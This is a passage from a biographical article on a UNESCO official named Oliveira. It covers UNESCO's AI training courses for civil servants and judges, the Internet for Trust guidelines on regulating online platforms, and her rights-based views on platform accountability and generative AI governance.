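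UNESCO developed the course with the SPARK-AI Alliance, a network it had set up with more than 50 organisations that train public officials. Countries that helped develop the course also contributed case studies from the Global South, according to AI for Good's *Equipping Civil Servants for the AI-Era* (2025), on an ITU website.

Neither announcement mentions the 2022 framework or Oliveira. The connection between the framework and the course is still fairly strong, because the same sector produced both, their subjects largely match, and the course carries out two of the report's recommendations, on open training materials and cooperation between training organisations. Oliveira helped coordinate the earlier work, but there is no evidence that she worked on the course.

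UNESCO began training judges on AI while Oliveira was in Paris. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AI and the Rule of Law* (2022) describes UNESCO's first online course on the subject, an introduction to how AI affects the rule of law. In February 2024, Oliveira reported that UNESCO was adding to its courses for the judiciary. It had also begun training legislators on AI with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments.

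Her role in this was probably supervisory, since one of the sections under her handled training for courts and parliaments. The work has continued without her. *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (Pingen, 2026) reports that UNESCO and Oxford have since launched another course for courts, on uses of AI such as legal research, translation and sentencing assessments.

### Online platforms and harmful content

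There is better evidence of Oliveira's personal involvement in Internet for Trust, UNESCO's project to write guidelines for regulating online platforms. In September 2022, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee let her attend a closed workshop of its working group on platform regulation. *Evento Internet for Trust* (Faulhaber, 2023), a trip report by a participant from the committee, says she was planning the Internet for Trust conference at the time and used the group's work as material for it. The conference was held in Paris from 21 to 23 February 2023, with more than 4,000 participants.

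UNESCO received about 10,000 comments from 132 countries on the guidelines, Oliveira said, and launched them at the end of 2023. She did not write them alone or decide what they contained, but they match the views she expressed in IGF's *Governing Tech for Peace* discussion on 8 October 2023.

She mainly argued there that governments should regulate how platforms work, not what people post on them. Instead of specifying which posts must come down, a law might require a platform to publish its standards, explain its decisions and give users a way to appeal. Oliveira thought the internet lacked transparency and above all accountability, without which people have little reason to behave responsibly.

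She objected to measures that protect one right by sacrificing another. She said some countries were blocking apps or features without thinking it through, and that this also silenced journalists and activists. UNESCO was not willing to give up freedom of expression or access to information to reduce harmful content.

Others at the Paris conference wanted to go further. According to Faulhaber, a letter from Brazil's President Lula called for global regulation that would make platforms responsible for their content. A platform can follow every procedure and still leave a dangerous post online, but content rules give governments a power they can use against critics. Faulhaber reports that participants worried about excessive censorship and also had doubts about leaving regulation to the companies.

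Oliveira said bluntly that many hopeful partnerships with technology companies fail because companies ask "what is in it for me?" and are reluctant to commit time and money. She recommended choosing high-priority projects in which companies could make a difference without a large, long-term commitment. Her example of a success was a UN technology lab that used augmented reality to show delegates in New York the conditions of displaced people in a war zone.

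These remarks are probably better evidence of her own opinions than her Beijing interview, since an official has little to gain by saying that partnerships like hers often fail. Her position on platforms was also UNESCO's.

### Information as a public good and generative AI

In its January 2023 interview with Oliveira, I4ADA asked about information as a public good and about how to help judges understand digital technology. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. The idea of information as a public good is that everyone benefits from reliable information, so societies should support it and keep it open.

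The next month she spoke at a session on generative AI during the Paris conference. UNESCO, the OECD and GlobalPolicy.AI organised the session to discuss how such systems affect regulation and information as a public good, according to Futurium's *Exploring the Potential and Challenges of Generative AI* (2023). The organisers planned to submit the results to consultations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

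Oliveira usually treated information as a matter of rights. At the October discussion on technology and peace, she described the CI Sector's task as defending freedom of expression and access to information, and added that digital exclusion gave only some people a voice. On this view, people need open information, a connection and the skills to take part.

She applied the same reasoning to AI. According to the IGF's record of that October's session on generative AI, she called for people to judge the technology by its effects on ethics, the environment and human rights, including privacy and access to information. She said AI systems should respect human rights, be open and accessible, and have many groups involved in governing them, which are the four principles behind UNESCO's internet indicators. She wanted the benefits to reach women, older people, people with disabilities and marginalised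 communities.

Most of this was UNESCO policy, and she did not discuss which rules would achieve it. Earlier in the session, a participant from Finland had said that people could already run language models on their own laptops, and that within about two years almost anyone would be able to develop one. The participant argued that governments could not supervise everybody but could still regulate commercial and official use. Trained civil servants would also make the most difference in official use.
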